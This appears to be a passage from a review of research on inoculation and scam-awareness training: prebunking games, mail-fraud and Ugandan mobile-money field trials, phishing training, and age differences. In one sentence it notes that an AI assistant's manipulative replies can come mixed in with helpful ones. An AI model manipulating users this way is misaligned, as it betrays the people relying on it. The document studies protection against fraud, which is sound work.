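Some evidence goes beyond invented headlines. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden, 2022) found that *Bad News* also gave players some resistance to misinformation that had gone viral on social media, though the participants were volunteers recruited through the game's own website. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, a text that encouraged people to think about accuracy made them slightly better at recognising false statements in favour of delaying climate action, without meaningfully changing their judgements of true statements. On balance, inoculation probably improves discernment a little, at least on material similar to the training. How much it also increases suspicion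 seems to vary with the headlines and the format.

### Spotting a tactic is not the same as judging the truth

Part of the confusion comes from what counts as a correct answer. In the 2022 video experiments, a post counted as manipulative if it used the technique and neutral if it did not, whether or not it was true. Outside the laboratory, people cannot tell whether a story is true from its emotional tone alone.

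In *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024) tested people's ability to recognise manipulation separately from their ability to judge truth. Across five studies with 7,286 people, they used headlines based on real true and false news, written with and without emotional manipulation, so a participant could recognise manipulation correctly and still be wrong about the facts. The emotional-language video again helped people identify manipulation, but it did not help them tell true headlines from false ones.

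Truth discernment did improve when the researchers combined the video with an accuracy prompt, because people believed more of the true headlines. According to a summary from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, the researchers' explanation is that people on social media tend to overlook accuracy. Someone who has just learned about emotional language may look for it in every headline without asking whether the story is true. Two of the people who made the 2022 videos co-authored the study, so the finding is hard to dismiss as an attack from outside.

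This matters for fraud because honest messages use pressure too. Someone who has learned only that urgency is a warning sign would treat an urgent call from their bank the same way as one from a scammer.

Newer videos have had mixed results. Biddlestone and co-authors tested three of them on 1,583 people. The videos covered polarisation, conspiracy theories and fake experts. All three helped viewers detect manipulative content without changing how they saw ordinary content, but only the polarisation video clearly improved their ability to tell the two apart.

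Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, analysed 214,646 fact-checked claims and found that about 65% relied on some form of authority and about 65% on an emotional appeal. They then taught people 13 groups of persuasion strategies and let them practise on three claims with feedback. To prevent blanket suspicion, they also reminded people that a persuasive message is not necessarily false. They split 749 US adults between this full briefing and four comparison conditions. Each participant rated 20 claims, and an AI model had written all the false ones.

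The briefing did not significantly improve discernment overall. On a seven-point scale, the gap between ratings of true and false claims was 0.23 points larger with the briefing than without it, which could easily be chance. The gap was 0.42 points larger on topics that participants called unfamiliar (plausible range 0.03 to 0.80), but almost unchanged on familiar ones. This makes sense, because people who already know the facts have less need to judge a claim by its style. The briefing did not make people cynical, since average belief in true claims was 5.08 or 5.09 in all five conditions.

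An accuracy prompt alone did not clearly help in this experiment either. When participants explained their ratings of false claims minutes later, only 4.1% of the explanations from briefed people named a strategy taught in the briefing, compared with 1.3% from people with no briefing.

### Prebunks that AI writes

Teaching people to recognise manipulation techniques is attractive partly because nobody can write a separate refutation for every rumour in time. AI may weaken that argument. In *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024) had a large language model, the type of system behind chatbots, write prebunking articles against five myths about the 2024 US election. For each myth, they gave the model an article promoting it, official information on election security, and instructions.

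They tested the articles on 4,293 registered voters shortly before the election. Participants first read either the prebunk or an AI-written article about office working, then a persuasive human-written article that promoted the myth. This is close to McGuire's original procedure.

On a scale from 0 to 10, average belief in the myth rose from 4.89 to 5.32 in the control group and fell from 4.85 to 4.78 among people who had read the prebunk. The prebunk barely changed what people already believed, so the difference of about half a point came almost entirely from blocking the persuasive article's effect. A smaller difference remained a week later. The prebunk also reduced the loss of confidence that officials would count votes accurately across the country, but this effect was no longer significant after a week. Republicans and Democrats responded similarly.

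Articles that people had reviewed worked no better than articles the model produced without human review. However, researchers had first revised the model's instructions repeatedly until its article on one myth needed no more editing, and the facts came from a government agency. With a tested template and reliable facts, an organisation could probably produce a warning about a new rumour within hours. A bank might do the same when a new scam script appears, but it would still have to get the warning to its customers before the scammers called.

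### From ratings to behaviour

Nearly all the results so far depend on ratings of posts, which are cheap to collect and easy to compare. But a participant who gives a post two points instead of three has not refused to do anything. The experimenter also asks participants to judge the post, which nobody asks them to do in ordinary life.

Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) removed that prompt in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*. Participants scrolled through a simulated feed and could like or share posts as they normally would. Partway through, they watched either the emotional-language video or a control video, then carried on scrolling. The researchers ran four of these experiments, with 3,832 people in total.

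The video reduced sharing of emotionally manipulative posts in only one of the four experiments. Every post in that experiment was invented, and the only manipulation technique was the one in the video. The effect was small (0.16 standard deviations), and it disappeared when the researchers added invented posts that used other techniques. It was also absent in two experiments with real tweets, but those results are less informative because an emotional tweet is not necessarily manipulative, and viewers may have had no reason to avoid sharing it. The result with mixed techniques is more worrying because that experiment included the same kind of manipulative posts, and the video did not reduce sharing of them.

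Inoculation worked better on another simulated platform. *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic* (McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that recorded whether 2,430 people in the UK engaged with real misinformation posts. Inoculation reduced engagement more than labels marking posts as false did. So the training can affect behaviour in some settings, but two experiments with different posts and different treatments can't show which ones.

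Tests on real platforms have run into practical problems. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, aimed video advertisements at 967,640 Twitter users and found no meaningful change in what they posted or shared. But Twitter's advertising system showed the videos to only about 7.5% of the people on the researchers' lists, and the researchers could not tell which ones, so even a useful effect would have been hard to detect. They could also get significant results in opposite directions depending on whether they compared the hours or the days around the campaign, which is a reason to distrust field studies that report a single time window chosen afterwards.

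Inoculation may sometimes work by keeping people away from a source. In *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources*, Chun, Durbin and colleagues (2024) warned people about dubious experts. The warning made them less likely to choose news from such sources, but it did not cancel the misinformation's effect on people who read it. Avoidance may help against phone fraud too, as the staged calls in Chicago suggested.

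None of these experiments involved a conversation, a payment or a relationship. Unlike a headline, a scammer can respond to doubt by answering it, changing the story or appealing to weeks of friendship. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) raise the same problem for chatbots in *AI Watchdog*. An AI assistant's helpful and manipulative replies come mixed together, and the user has to decide what to do while the conversation is still going on.

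## Trials of scam training, online and in the field

Short games and exercises make people better at spotting scams in online tests, at least for a few weeks. The effects on real behaviour are smaller. In two field trials, one with victims of mail fraud in the United States and one with mobile-money users in Uganda, trained people were roughly a fifth less likely to send money to a scammer or to report a loss. Phishing training for hospital staff made almost no difference.

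### Online trials with simulated scams

*ShieldUp!* is a mobile game that uses technique-based inoculation against scams common in India. Players work through increasingly difficult scam scenarios, choose how to respond, and then read which tactics the scammer used. The game covers six tactics, including urgency, false authority and the "foot in the door", where a scammer starts with a small request before making larger ones. Roy, G and Mukherjee (2025) tested the game by randomly assigning 3,000 people in India to play it for about 15 minutes, spend about 10 minutes on awareness videos and safety tips, or play an unrelated game for about 8 minutes as a control.

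Everyone took a test before and after this, with ten interactive scenarios, five scams and five genuine. For each, they said how likely they were to carry on, whether it was a scam, and how sure they were. The genuine scenarios let researchers check whether people were suspicious in general.

Players improved more at identifying scams than either of the other groups. But players and video watchers also became warier of some genuine offers, such as cashback rewards and shopping discounts. Roy and colleagues scored the two halves of the test separately and did not calculate d′, so part of the immediate gain may just be a greater readiness to call anything a scam.

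The researchers tested the two trained groups again after 21 days. The extra suspicion had gone, but players were still better at spotting scams than at the start, which suggests better discernment. However, the researchers did not retest the control group, so they can't rule out that anyone would do better on a third attempt at much the same test. The game and the test also drew on the same 31 accounts of real scams, which probably favoured players over people who had watched other organisations' videos.

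A trial for Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, showed that untrained people can improve. Ofcom first published it in *Harnessing the power of serious games to protect people against romance fraud* (2025). In Ofcom's game, players accept or reject dating profiles, then chat with their matches by choosing from set replies. They get feedback when they miss a warning sign, such as a match who tries to turn them against their friends. Tattan-Birch, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Love, Lies and Learning in Online Dating*, randomly assigned 4,201 UK adults to the game, written advice about romance scams, or a control group. Everyone then responded to scam and legitimate messages in a simulated dating app, immediately and again four weeks later.

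| | Game | Written advice | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to scam messages, straight afterwards | 85% | 76% | 60% |
| Correct responses to scam messages, four weeks later | 75% | 71% | 70% |
| Encouraging responses to legitimate messages | 51% | 46% | 37% |

Straight after training, the odds ratio was 6.33 for players against the control group (95% confidence interval 5.48 to 7.31) and 2.08 for players against readers of the advice (1.81 to 2.39). A ratio of 6.33 means that players' odds of scoring above any given level on the test were about six times those of the control group, not that players did six times as well. After four weeks, the ratios were 1.42 against the control group (1.19 to 1.72) and 1.38 against readers of the advice (1.15 to 1.66).

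The players' lead over the control group shrank from 25 percentage points to 5 because the players' score fell by 10 points and the control group's rose by 10. The control group had no training, but its members may have learned something from the first test, or the less careful participants may have dropped out before the second. Without a control group at four weeks, the researchers would have compared the players' 75% with the 60% that untrained people scored at the start, and the lasting effect would have looked like 15 points instead of 5.

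Players gave more encouraging replies to legitimate messages than the control group did (odds ratio 2.81), so the game did not make them more suspicious of everyone. If an unencouraging reply to a legitimate message counts as a false alarm, the averages in the table give a d′ of about 1.1 for players, 0.6 for readers of the advice and roughly zero for the control group. These estimates are rough, because people turn down genuine matches for many reasons.

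Even a few minutes of practice can help. Robb and Wendel (2021), in *Assessing Vulnerability to Social Security Scams*, studied imposter scams, in which criminals pose as a trusted organisation such as the Social Security Administration, which pays US state pensions. They recruited a nationally representative sample of more than 1,000 US adults, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. The study had four groups, according to *People Can Spot a Scam After Seeing Fakes*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College. The first practised on a simulated email account with copies of genuine messages and imitation scams. They could check the sender or click on links before deciding whether a message was genuine, then got the right answer and tips for next time. One fake came from socialsecurity.org, but the agency's real website is ssa.gov. The second group read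 advice about imposter scams, the third read the agency's own warnings, and the fourth read about internet addiction as a control.

The practice took about four and a half minutes. In a test some days later, only the people who had practised were significantly better at spotting scams, and they trusted genuine messages no less than before. The benefit extended to emails from fake Amazon staff, so it did not depend on the organisation in the training, but it did not extend to letters or text messages. People may have mainly learned to check email addresses and links, which would explain this result. This is a serious limit for older adults, since people over 80 most often lose money through a phone call.

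DeLiema, Robb and Wendel tested a similar exercise in *What does trust have to do with it?* (2024). Trained people opened fewer suspicious links without becoming mistrustful of legitimate emails and websites, but the benefit declined after two weeks, according to *Yes, You Can be Trained to Detect Imposter Scams* from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College.

### Letters to victims of mail fraud

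Participants in the online trials had no money at stake. The best evidence about real payments by older people comes from a trial with the US Postal Inspection Service, which investigates mail crime. When inspectors find an address where a scammer collects payments, they hold the envelopes sent there. Some months later, the envelopes go back to the victims with a return-to-sender sticker and no explanation. Many of these victims have sent a fee to claim a nonexistent lottery prize, or money for a supposed psychic to tell their future.

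Langton, Preble and colleagues (2023), in *Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention*, used the return addresses on these envelopes to find 2,857 households and randomly divided them into three groups. The Inspection Service wrote to one group to tell them they had paid a scammer, warn them that others might write, and explain how to spot a mail scam. Another group received the same letter and five more items over about seven weeks, including a mock newspaper and a greeting card thanking them for being a "Fraud Fighter". The control group got only their returned envelopes. For the next four months, inspectors recorded which addresses sent money to a scammer again.

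| | No mailing | One letter | Letter and five further items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 766 | 763 | 724 |
| Responded to another scam | 28.6% | 26.2% | 23.5% |
| Of long-term victims | 31.6% | 28.6% | 25.6% |
| Of people known to have paid only once | 8.9% | 6.5% | 6.5% |

*Calling All Fraud Fighters!* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2026) found that the full set of mailings reduced the share of households that paid again by five percentage points, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.029). The difference for the single letter was 2.4 points and could easily be due to chance. Only 20 of the people known to have paid once before did so again, so the last row provides very little evidence.

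The five-point drop is a relative reduction of 17.9%. *A Fraud Awareness Mail Campaign Significantly Reduces Rates of Revictimization* (DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues, 2024) gives 22.4%, and *The effectiveness of a Fraud Fighter counter-messaging campaign* (Langton and DeLiema, 2025) repeats it as 22%. That figure is too high. It matches the fall in the number of households that paid again, from 219 to 170, which does not account for the smaller size of the group that got the mailings.

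The mailings may have worked only on people who pay occasionally. Among long-term victims, whose addresses also appeared in scammers' customer records from 1999 to 2018, the share who responded exactly once was 17.7% without mailings and 11.7% with all of them. The share who responded two or more times was 13.9% in both groups. Langton and colleagues found no significant difference in how often people responded, so this pattern may be due to chance. If it is real, the savings would be smaller than the headline result suggests, because the 9% of victims in the scammers' records who had paid more than 20 times accounted for 62% of the losses.

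Some features of the trial probably made the mailings look less effective than they were. The researchers removed every address that had mail returned as undelivered. They removed more from the group sent several mailings (229) than from the control group (186), presumably because each extra mailing was another chance for one to come back. People who have moved or died don't answer scams, so removing more of them would raise that group's apparent rate of repeat payments. The researchers also couldn't see postmarks, so some of the payments they counted may have been mailed before the first letter arrived.

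Other features may have made the mailings look more effective than they were. The last item went out in early May and the monitoring ended in late July, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted beyond the summer. Inspectors could see only payments to addresses they had already identified, not money lost by phone or online. They also didn't record whether people stopped answering genuine appeals, such as those from charities.

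Still, this trial measured real payments by the people who most need fraud training. *Who Experiences Mass Marketing Fraud in America?* (DeLiema, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports that those who answered a follow-up survey were 74 on average. Most had paid scammers many times, and six in ten of the long-term victims rarely used the internet, so an online game would not have reached them. Langton and DeLiema leave open whether a similar campaign would work against scams that arrive by phone or social media, or for people who have not yet been victims.

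### A phone game in Uganda

In Uganda, many people keep and send money through mobile phone accounts, and scammers call them to ask for their PINs. *Building Critical Capabilities to Combat Digital Financial Fraud* (Bird and Mazer, 2026) tested an audio game that works on any basic phone. Players follow Sarah and Robert, a couple with a small business, through several scams, such as a call from someone claiming to be from the mobile-money company. Under time pressure, players press keys to decide what the couple should do, then hear what happens. The game teaches them to "stop, check, act", which means pausing, verifying the request through a trusted channel, then refusing or reporting it.

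The trial included 27,162 mobile-money users, and the researchers measured the results six to nine months later. That is much longer than in the online trials. GASA's *What Uganda’s IVR Trial Shows About Practice-Based Scam Prevention*, from an international anti-scam alliance, gives the main outcomes. (IVR, or interactive voice response, is the technology that lets callers answer by pressing keys.)

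| | Control | Offered training |
|---|---|---|
| Lost money to fraud in the past six months | 7.1% | 5.7% |
| The same, women only | 8.3% | 5.7% |
| Shared phone, SIM or PIN information | 19.7% | 17.6% |
| Checked for unknown SIM cards in their name | 21.2% | 24.9% |

Bird and Mazer's headline claim is that trained users lost 20% less money. The fall from 7.1% to 5.7% is also 20%, but it is in the share of people reporting any loss, not the amount lost. Untrained women were well above the average, while trained women were at the same level as the trained group as a whole, so the game must have helped women much more than men.

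These results are self-reported, and people who have taken a course on fraud may be more reluctant to admit being defrauded. The complaint records don't have this problem. Bird and Mazer sent the same text reminders to some trained and some untrained users, then checked who complained to Uganda's telecoms regulator. Among trained users, the share who filed a fraud complaint rose by 0.36 percentage points from a base of 0.7%. Untrained users who got the texts did nothing more to protect themselves. Trained users also saved and borrowed more through mobile money and were more likely to call it safe, so the training doesn't seem to have scared them away from the service.

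The training was popular, which must have helped. Of those who started the game, 93% finished both levels and 58% played more than once, although it took 18 minutes on average. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists describe their experiments in advance, mentions a reward for completing each level. It also puts everyone over 44 in a single age group, so the trial was not designed to show much about people in their seventies. The average loss to fraud in Uganda is about $22, and a routine that protects someone from a quick request for a PIN may not protect a retired person from an investment scam that lasts months.

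Four weeks after the game, the effect in the Ofcom trial was similar to those in the mail and Uganda trials. Ofcom's players made 63% fewer mistakes with scam messages than the control group did straight after the game, and 17% fewer four weeks later. The reductions in the two field trials were 18% and 20%. The three trials measured different things, so the match may be a coincidence, but a reduction of about a fifth is a more sensible expectation for scam training than results measured minutes afterwards.

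### Phishing training at work

Employers have far more experience with scam training than banks or charities do. Many send their staff fake phishing emails and direct anyone who clicks the link to a training page. The design is strong in theory because people practise on realistic scams, get feedback as soon as they make a mistake, and don't know in advance that they are taking a test.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees of a large health system in San Diego. Over eight months the employer sent them ten different phishing emails. Staff who clicked saw one of four kinds of training, either static or interactive, and either general or specific to the email that had fooled them. A control group saw only an error page.

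Training reduced the average failure rate by only 2%. The wording of the email mattered much more, since some emails fooled 1% or 2% of recipients and others more than 30%. Over the whole trial, more than half of the staff clicked at least once, whether or not they had received training. How recently someone had completed the yearly security course made no difference.

One reason is that few staff absorbed the training. A typical email fooled about 10% of staff, so the other 90% saw no training that month. Of the people who reached a training page, more than half left within ten seconds, and fewer than a quarter completed it. Those who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but people who finish training may be more careful anyway. Completing the static version was associated with more clicking later.

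Earlier results were no better. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a 15-month study of about 14,000 employees, half of those who clicked saw a training page. In that half, 801 people went on to click on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the untrained half. A follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), suggests that such training can leave employees overconfident. Ho and colleagues note that the training in this later study helped a little, but no more than emails warning staff of the consequences of failing again. Most of the benefit may therefore come from being reminded that phishing exists.

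*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) is more favourable to training. Employees who received regular fake emails with immediate feedback became 52% less susceptible within six to eight months. But susceptibility can fall over time for reasons unrelated to training. In the same workplace, it dropped in the summer, when about a quarter of staff were on leave. Some emails also fooled 15 times as many people as others, so a few easy-to-spot ones late in the year could look like progress. The randomised trials avoid this problem by comparing trained and untrained people over the same period, so they deserve more weight.

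Training could work better or worse for retired people than for hospital staff. Hospital staff handle a lot of email under time pressure, and a mistake harms their employer more than it harms them. A retired person may have more time to finish a course and a stronger reason to remember it, but no one can require them to take it.

### Why practice tends to beat advice

In direct comparisons, people who practised usually did better than people who only read or watched something. This is probably partly because practice demands more attention, since a player has to make decisions to continue, while a reader can skim a leaflet or close a web page.

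Making mistakes during training may also be useful. *Harnessing the power of serious games to protect people against romance scams* reports that 61% of players in Ofcom's trial accepted a profile with signs of being AI-generated, 40% accepted one that was too good to be true, and 12% accepted a match who wanted to leave the dating app early. Someone who only reads that fake profiles exist can easily assume that they would spot one, but a player who has just accepted one can't. One player told interviewers, "It lets me make the mistake then warns me". In McGuire's terms, the mistake produces threat, the realisation that one is open to attack, which a list of tips may fail to produce.

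Practice can also include genuine messages. Robb and Wendel's participants saw genuine emails and learned when they had wrongly rejected one, which gave them a chance to learn to tell scams from ordinary requests. Written advice mostly lists warning signs, which people may also apply to genuine messages. Bird and Mazer say that campaigns based on tips tend to make people more cautious without improving their judgement.

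The comparisons are not entirely fair, however. *ShieldUp!* took 50% longer than the videos, and the Ugandan game took 18 minutes, while a text message takes a few seconds to read. The tests also resembled the games, which gave people who had practised on a simulated dating app or email account an advantage over those who had read a leaflet.

The mail-fraud trial worked with only printed material, though it had other strengths. The letters came from an official body, referred to a payment the household had actually sent, and arrived through the same channel as the scams. In the more successful group, the mailings continued for weeks. In the hospital, by contrast, people had interactive training available but ignored it, and the results were poor. How many people complete a course, and whether it reaches them when they are at risk, may matter as much as its format.

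### Fear, urgency and affection

Scammers try to stop people from using what they know by putting them in what Roy and colleagues call a "hot" emotional state, in which fear, excitement or greed makes them act on impulse. Participants in an online trial are calm, and those in the *ShieldUp!* test had good reason to be on guard because half of what they saw was a scam. A woman who hears that her grandson is in prison has no such warning. She may know that this is a common scam but not think of it until she has sent the money.

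Urgency works partly by taking away the time to check. In the online tests, people could consider each message before answering, and nobody argued with them. The older victims who told the FTC that threats of legal action had rushed them into paying were dealing with a live caller who could answer their doubts. *ScamPilot* (Hoffman, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to simulate scam conversations for inoculation training, so people can practice against a scammer who responds to what they say, though the simulation still can't make them believe that their savings are in danger.

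Affection is harder to include in a course. One man who played Ofcom's game praised it for condensing a long process into something "bite-sized", but condensing removes the slow growth of affection that makes romance fraud effective. In the game, a stranger produces several warning signs within minutes. In a real case, the signs are weeks apart and come from someone the victim has grown fond of, who may be the only person who asks how their day was. By then, a request for money seems to come from a friend in trouble, and the victim has good reasons to explain the signs away. Ofcom tested players on messages from strangers, so the trial measured whether they would avoid starting such a relationship but not whether they could leave one.

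This is a reason to teach people what to do as well as what to recognise. A person who always hangs up and rings the bank on the number printed on their card is safe from a fake bank call even if it convinces them. The Ugandan game taught a routine of this kind, which may be one reason its effects were still there after six months. For romance and prize scams, the equivalent would be to talk to somebody before sending money, but many victims don't. Of the mail-fraud victims who answered a question about this after receiving the letters, 64% to 75% had told no one what had happened.

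## What the trials show about age

Older adults can learn from this kind of training, but few trials show whether they learn as much as younger people. When researchers have compared age groups, older participants have often gained slightly less, sometimes because they started with higher scores. In the most detailed test, a short lesson made people of all ages more suspicious of emails but no better at telling scams from genuine messages.

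Barnett, Warmelink and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological Interventions for Mis/Disinformation Detection*, looked for studies from 2004 to 2024 that tested ways of helping people aged 50 and over detect false information online. They kept 16 articles from more than a thousand search results. Only four were about prebunking: three on *Bad News* and one on a quiz about fake accounts. One of the *Bad News* experiments had five participants over 50.

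Some of the missing evidence may already exist in researchers' unpublished data. Barnett and colleagues rejected 40 articles because age was not part of the analysis, but only 11 because everyone in the sample was under 50. Reanalysing existing data would be a cheap way to learn more, at least about people in their fifties and sixties.

### Smaller gains and high starting scores

The best-known age result comes from *Bad News* players in Sweden, Germany, Greece and Poland. After the game, players rated fake posts as less reliable (an effect of 0.37 standard deviations), but older players improved less than younger ones (β = −0.082). If this coefficient is standardised, as the symbol suggests, a player one standard deviation older than average improved by about 0.08 standard deviations less, which is a small difference. The game's designers had aimed it at people aged 15 to 35, and they thought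 this and older players' weaker digital skills might explain the difference. The players had also chosen to play, so the older ones were probably not typical of their age group.

Of the ten articles in the review that compared age groups, six reported that older adults did worse or improved less. But a small improvement can mean that someone had little left to learn. Craig and Vijaykumar showed people in the UK infographics correcting health myths. Those over 55 were already so good at spotting health misinformation that the infographics could hardly improve their scores. Huff and Umanath found that stronger warnings with examples helped younger adults more than people over 65, who already noticed contradictions without them. Both results fit the headline experiments, in which older people were better at telling true headlines from false ones to begin with. Researchers should therefore report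 final scores as well as improvements.

Several interventions also had unwanted effects on older people. In Spain, people over 50 who attended at least five sessions of a media literacy course got better at recognising true headlines, but improved less at recognising false ones. They nevertheless became more confident in their judgements, which Barnett and colleagues interpret as overconfidence. In China, a reminder to think about accuracy made people less willing to engage with any news, true or false. And in the UK and Germany, some older people believed a myth more firmly after reading a correction.

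Barnett and colleagues still conclude that the interventions "consistently improved misinformation detection". That conclusion is too generous, because they counted a study as showing a benefit if older adults improved in detection, thinking or behaviour, even if the same study found harm. The 16 articles are decent evidence that older adults can benefit from some training, but they don't show how large the benefit is.

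A doctoral student at Georgia State University compared inoculation in younger and older adults. Some participants received an inoculation against one manipulation technique, and the rest received nothing. Everyone then looked at neutral and manipulative social media posts and rated how true headlines were, immediately and again two weeks later. Some headlines repeated what participants had already seen. People tend to find a claim more believable when they have seen it before (the illusory truth effect), and this effect was larger among the older adults.

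The inoculation did not reduce belief in misinformation at any age, and it did not weaken the illusory truth effect. It was also unrelated to how threatened participants felt or how much they mentally argued back, the two steps through which inoculation is supposed to work. The treatment may have been too weak to start that process, in which case we can learn little about age from the result. People who argued back were better at telling true headlines from false ones, so a treatment that got older people to do this might still help them.

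### Learning to doubt and learning to check

Alberts, Espiritu and Castel (2026), in *Spot the Scam*, measured discernment and response bias separately in 106 students aged 18 to 34 and 108 older adults aged 54 to 81 (average 70). Everyone judged 24 emails about money, surveys or account security, half of them scams. They then did one of three short activities and judged 24 new emails.

The read-only group read a list of common signs of a scam email: a wrong sender address, misspellings, urgency, and a request to click on a link or give sensitive information. The interactive group read the same list and typed out what they had learned. They then looked at three scam emails and had to click on two suspicious features in each before continuing. The control group got no list. To keep the activities similar in length, the control and read-only groups also looked at the three scam emails, but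 only rated their relevance.

The table gives the older adults' results before and after the activity. The values of d′ (discernment) and c (response bias) come from applying the standard formulas to each group's percentages.

| Older adults | Scams caught | Genuine emails accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 71% → 68% | 62% → 60% | 0.86 → 0.72 | −0.12 → −0.11 |
| Read-only | 73% → 80% | 59% → 50% | 0.84 → 0.84 | −0.19 → −0.42 |
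| Interactive | 70% → 77% | 56% → 45% | 0.68 → 0.61 | −0.19 → −0.43 |

After the session, the control group caught 68% of scams and wrongly rejected 40% of genuine emails. The interactive group, who had practised, caught 77% of scams but wrongly rejected 55% of genuine emails. We can measure how well each group told scams from genuine emails with d′, which is the z-score of the first rate minus the z-score of the second. It was 0.47 − (−0.25) = 0.72 for the control group and 0.74 − 0.13 = 0.61 for the interactive group. So the interactive group caught more scams because they called more emails scams, and they were no better at telling the two kinds apart.

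Alberts and colleagues calculated d′ for each person and then compared the groups, which is more accurate than pooling everyone's answers. They reached the same conclusion, that neither activity changed discernment in either age group, but both activities made people more inclined to answer "scam". Across both age groups, the average c fell from −0.16 to −0.52 in the interactive group and from −0.19 to −0.40 in the read-only group, and barely changed in the control group.

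The students in the interactive group may have learned a little. They caught 69% of scams before the activity and 85% after, but their acceptance of genuine emails fell from 62% to 48%. Pooled in the same way, these rates give a rise in d′ from 0.80 to 0.99. However, Alberts and colleagues found no reliable age difference in how the activities affected discernment. With about 36 people of each age in each group, only a large difference would have been clear.

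Half the emails in the test were scams, which makes the harm from extra suspicion look small. Suppose an older person receives 100 emails, of which 5 are scams. At the control group's rates, they would catch 3.4 of the scams and reject 38 of the 95 genuine emails. At the interactive group's rates, they would catch 3.85 scams and reject about 52 genuine emails. They would reject about 32 more genuine emails for each extra scam they caught. At the read-only group's rates, they would reject about 16 more. People don't reject half of their everyday email, so the real numbers would be lower.

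Alberts and colleagues regard the added caution as a benefit. They compare it to airport security, where it is better to spend a few minutes searching an extra bag than to miss a weapon that could kill people. The comparison holds only if people check a suspicious email instead of deleting it.

The confidence ratings suggest that people might not check. Older adults were more confident than students (an average of 7.6 against 6.8 on a scale from 0 to 10) but judged slightly fewer emails correctly (64% against 67%). Older adults who read the list became more confident in their verdicts on genuine emails but accepted fewer of them (50%, down from 59%). In the interactive group, across both age groups, the surer people were about a genuine email, the more likely they were to be wrong.

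The content of the lesson probably explains part of this. It was based on Robb and Wendel's experiment but, unlike theirs, it let people practise only on scams, even though genuine emails also contain links and deadlines. Misspellings are also a poor warning sign to teach now that criminals can use AI to write their messages. *Navigating persuasive strategies in online health misinformation*, based on interviews with older adults, recommends teaching people how persuasive arguments work, because carefully made misinformation lacks the poor spelling and layout that many courses warn about.

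An American course for older adults had the opposite effect on suspicion. *MediaWise for Seniors* is a standalone online course of about an hour, which a non-profit journalism organisation offered before the 2020 presidential election. It mainly teaches people to open a new browser tab and see what other sources say about a claim, and to search for where a picture came from. In *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults*, Moore and Hancock (2022) surveyed 143 people who completed the course (average age 67) and a control group of 238 (average age 64). Each person judged three true and three false headlines before the course, and six different ones afterwards.

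| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Course, all headlines judged correctly | 64% | 85% |
| Course, true headlines only | 52% | 88% |
| Course, false headlines only | 75% | 82% |
| Control, all headlines judged correctly | 55% | 57% |

Most of the improvement was in recognising true news. If a false headline judged false counts as a hit, applying the same formulas to these percentages shows d′ rising from about 0.7 to 2.1. Response bias shifted from leaning towards "false" (c = −0.31) to leaning slightly towards "true" (c = 0.13). These figures are rough, partly because Moore and Hancock left out answers at the midpoint of the scale.

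Participants could look up the headlines while they answered, which probably explains why the improvement was so large. *Effectiveness of Interventions for Addressing Digital Exclusion in Older Adults*, a review of programmes for older people, reports that the probability that someone in the course researched a headline before judging it rose from 4% to 71%. They may not have become better at judging a headline by its wording, but they learned to look it up instead of relying on their own judgement. This habit is useful and could reduce unnecessary suspicion as well as error, but it is easier to apply to a news story that fact-checkers have already covered than to a phone call from someone who pressures you to stay on the line.

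However, the comparison between the groups is weak because Moore and Hancock did not assign people to them at random. The people who took the course had signed up for it, while the control group came from a commercial survey panel and scored lower from the start. The results also exclude anyone who did not finish the course. Moore, Tran and colleagues (2024) later described a plan for an experiment with 1,600 people, because the methods of earlier studies make it hard to tell whether such courses cause the improvement and whether it lasts.

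### Practising on a simulated scammer

Older people in China have tried more active practice with a chatbot that plays the scammer. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer*, recruited 144 people aged 50 and over through a community centre. Everyone first read about the tactics scammers use to sell older people false investments and health products, such as promising high returns at low risk or exaggerating an illness. A control group did only this reading.

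The other participants then used an imitation of the messaging app WeChat. One group chatted with a scammer played by GPT-4o, an AI model from OpenAI. A second group tried to talk a potential victim, also played by GPT-4o, out of falling for a scam. A third group read a finished conversation between a scammer and a victim. Afterwards, everyone read new scam conversations and identified the tactics in them from a list of six.

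The score was twice the number of correct picks, divided by the sum of the number of picks and the number of tactics present, so a perfect answer scored 1. If a conversation contained three tactics and someone picked three, two of them correctly, the score would be (2 × 2) ÷ (3 + 3) = 0.67.

| | Helped a victim | Chatted with a scammer | Read a conversation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40 | 33 | 35 | 36 |
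| Score straight afterwards | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| People who came back a month later | 31 | 17 | 17 | 19 |
| Their score straight afterwards | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Their score after a month | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |

Straight after the session, both groups that had chatted did significantly better than the control group, while the group that had only read a conversation did not. Since 40% of participants had not gone beyond primary school, this is encouraging evidence that practice with a chatbot can also help people who are not confident computer users. After a month, the groups no longer differed significantly. The three trained groups had kept their scores, but the control group had improved, as untrained people did in Ofcom's trial. Only 84 people returned, so a real difference could have gone unnoticed.

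Every conversation in the test was a scam. Deng and colleagues left out genuine ones because they wanted to measure whether people could identify particular tactics. The experiment therefore can't show whether participants became more suspicious of honest messages, as happened with the emails at UCLA.

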